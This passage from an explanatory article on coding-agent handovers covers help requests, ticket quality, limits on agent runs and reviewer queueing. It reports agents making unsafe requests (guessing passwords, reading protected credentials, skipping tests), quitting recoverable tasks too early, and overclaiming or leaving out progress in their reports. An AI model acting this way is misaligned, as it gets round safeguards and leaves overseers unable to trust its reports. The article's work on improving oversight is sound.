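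Unsafe requests included guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and skipping tests. Every detected request of this kind came after the agent had enough evidence to know it was stuck. Even without the tool for asking for help, agents could end honestly by submitting their work as unverified. An explicit invitation to ask for help made the difference, though the experiment can't separate the tool's effect from that of the instructions that came with it.

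Models responded very differently. Kimi K2.5 hit the limit 73 percentage points less often with the tool, while the smaller Qwen3-Coder model filed a ticket in only 19.7% of the runs that needed one. For that model, Chen and colleagues added a program that recognised the evidence and reminded the agent to review what it could still do. On a new set of tasks, this raised the share of blocked runs that asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%. Once a run asked, a script removed the fault, and the share of blocked runs solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. These figures imply that about half the runs that asked for help went on to succeed, roughly the model's success rate when nothing was wrong, so the main obstacle was getting the model to ask.

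Giving an agent an easy way to stop can also make it give up too soon. When a fault would have cleared after two failed calls, GPT-5.6 Terra sometimes filed a ticket instead of trying again, and its success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. A scaffold could prevent some of these stops by retrying the failed command before accepting the ticket.

### What a useful handover contains

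Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Terra judge 3,149 of the tickets. It found that 74.1% contained enough for the recipient to act on. Almost all explained the blocker, the help needed and the condition for resuming, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress. This may be partly because the form asked about the blocker, the evidence, the attempted fixes and the help needed, but not about finished work. Terra rated its own tickets highest. It wasn't told which model had written each ticket, but judges tend to favour models that make similar mistakes, so the ranking of models is less trustworthy than the overall pattern.

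The next table shows a handover for a version of the auth.ts job. The agent fixes two of the three tests, but the third calls a login service, and the agent doesn't have the password. The user also wants the program to refuse expired sessions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Reason for stopping** | Blocked. The test login service rejected three requests because the project has no password for it. |
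| **State of the repository** | Branch `fix-auth`, commit `4e1c9a2`. Changed `auth.ts`; added `session-expiry.test.ts`. No uncommitted edits. The database is unchanged. |
| **Verified** | Two of the three original tests pass. The agent ran them after its last edit, with `npm test -- auth`. |
| **Not verified** | The third original test, and the refusal of expired sessions. The new test for expired sessions also needs the service and has never passed. |
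| **What failed** | A stand-in for the login service made the third test pass, but it accepted any password. The agent removed it. |
| **Decision needed** | Will someone with access to the service supply a test password? If not, should the agent build a more realistic stand-in? |
| **How to resume** | Set `AUTH_TEST_PASSWORD`, then run the same command. If both remaining tests pass, review the patch. |
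| **How to undo** | Delete the branch. The main branch is unchanged. |
| **Worth knowing** | The service reports expiry times in seconds, but `auth.ts` uses milliseconds. |

The user can act on this without reading the whole record. "Two of three tests pass" would be much less useful without the command and its timing. Including the failed stand-in is useful too, since the next agent would probably try it otherwise.

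The last field follows the practice of a developer on slhck.info, who asks agents to list "undocumented gotchas" and considers this list the most important part of a handover. Agents often discover constraints and dead ends that never get into the code. The developer prefers a handover document to an automatic summary of the conversation because a person can read it and question its assumptions before the next session begins.

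That developer keeps the handover in the repository, where the next agent can find it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests agents without such a handover on 20 successive requests to change the same code. Each request starts a new conversation with no summary of the last, so the agent has only the new specification and the files the previous agent left.

The scaffold should fill in everything it can establish itself, including the branch, the changed files and the last test result, because agents' own reports often claim too much. It should include new files, since a patch without them could give the user code that depends on a missing file. The main correction for leftover changes in *Done, But Still Working* excluded new files. The model still has to write the explanations. *sudo L7* (2026), which tests whether agents can work like senior engineers, grades explanations separately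 from the code, so an agent can lose marks on a working patch for concealing an important failure or not explaining the remaining limitations.

### Work left unfinished at a limit

A run that hits a limit may end without a handover, but its code can still be good. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found that 22 of 81 runs cancelled at a time limit had already produced a patch that passed the tests. Testing the leftover code before discarding it usually costs far less than another attempt.

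Grading whatever an interrupted run leaves behind can also mislead. *SaltBench* (2026) measures agents on software that a computer can prove correct. The first time its token limit stopped a run in one of its proof systems, the checker graded a half-finished edit in which the agent had assumed two statements it had not yet proved. *SaltBench* now records such runs as "halted" and keeps the grade only as a diagnostic. Counting them as failures would make the measured success rate depend on the choice of budget. A handover to a user should likewise label the run as halted and report test results for the last complete version separately from the interrupted edit.

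An agent can prepare to hand back its work if it knows a limit is coming. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) allowed mini-SWE-agent 120 commands per turn. When the agents couldn't see how many they had used, they tended to use them all exploring and submit nothing, so the researchers added a running count.

*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) uses a second model to advise the agent. Once the agent has used 100 of its 150 steps, the adviser is warned that unsubmitted work will be lost. If the agent seems stuck in a loop, the adviser is instructed to tell it to submit at once. This makes sense on a benchmark, where a missing patch scores nothing and a poor one might pass. In ordinary use, the scaffold should save the work regardless and ask for a handover while the agent still has a few steps left. That removes the incentive to present an incomplete patch as finished.

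### Every stop joins a queue

Someone still has to read a clear handover. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, so agents that run day and night will make most of their stops outside those hours.

Even a person who does nothing but answer agents can fall behind quickly. Suppose each agent stops twice an hour and works on another task while the stopped one waits for review. Each review takes five minutes on average. The waiting times below come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that agents stop at random times and that some reviews take much longer than others.

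| Agents | Stops per hour | Share of the reviewer's time | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 67% | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 83% | 25 minutes |
| 6 | 12 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A fifth agent increases the number of stops by a quarter but makes the average wait two and a half times as long. A sixth leaves the reviewer no spare time to catch up after a busy period.

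Better handovers shorten the wait by much more than they shorten each review. With five agents, cutting the average review from five minutes to four reduces the wait from 25 minutes to 8. But in Terra's ratings, about 26% of tickets left out something important. If a complete ticket takes 4 minutes to deal with and an incomplete one takes 12, the average is 6.1 minutes. Five agents then create 61 minutes of reviewing every hour, which is more than one person can do.

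Fewer stops also help, as long as the scaffold doesn't suppress useful ones. If twenty runs need the same password, the scaffold should send one request and resume all twenty when the reviewer answers. It can put questions about possible harm first in the queue, followed by those the reviewer can answer in seconds to let an agent continue. Sending the reviewer every small choice would lengthen the queue and encourage careless approvals, which make a pause useless.

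A handover can also go out of date while it waits for review. If a colleague changes auth.ts while a run is paused overnight, the agent's test results no longer apply to the current code. The scaffold should compare the repository with the commit named in the handover and rerun the tests before the agent continues. It should also limit the number of unanswered stops. Once ten are waiting, for example, it could delay new runs until the reviewer has answered some.
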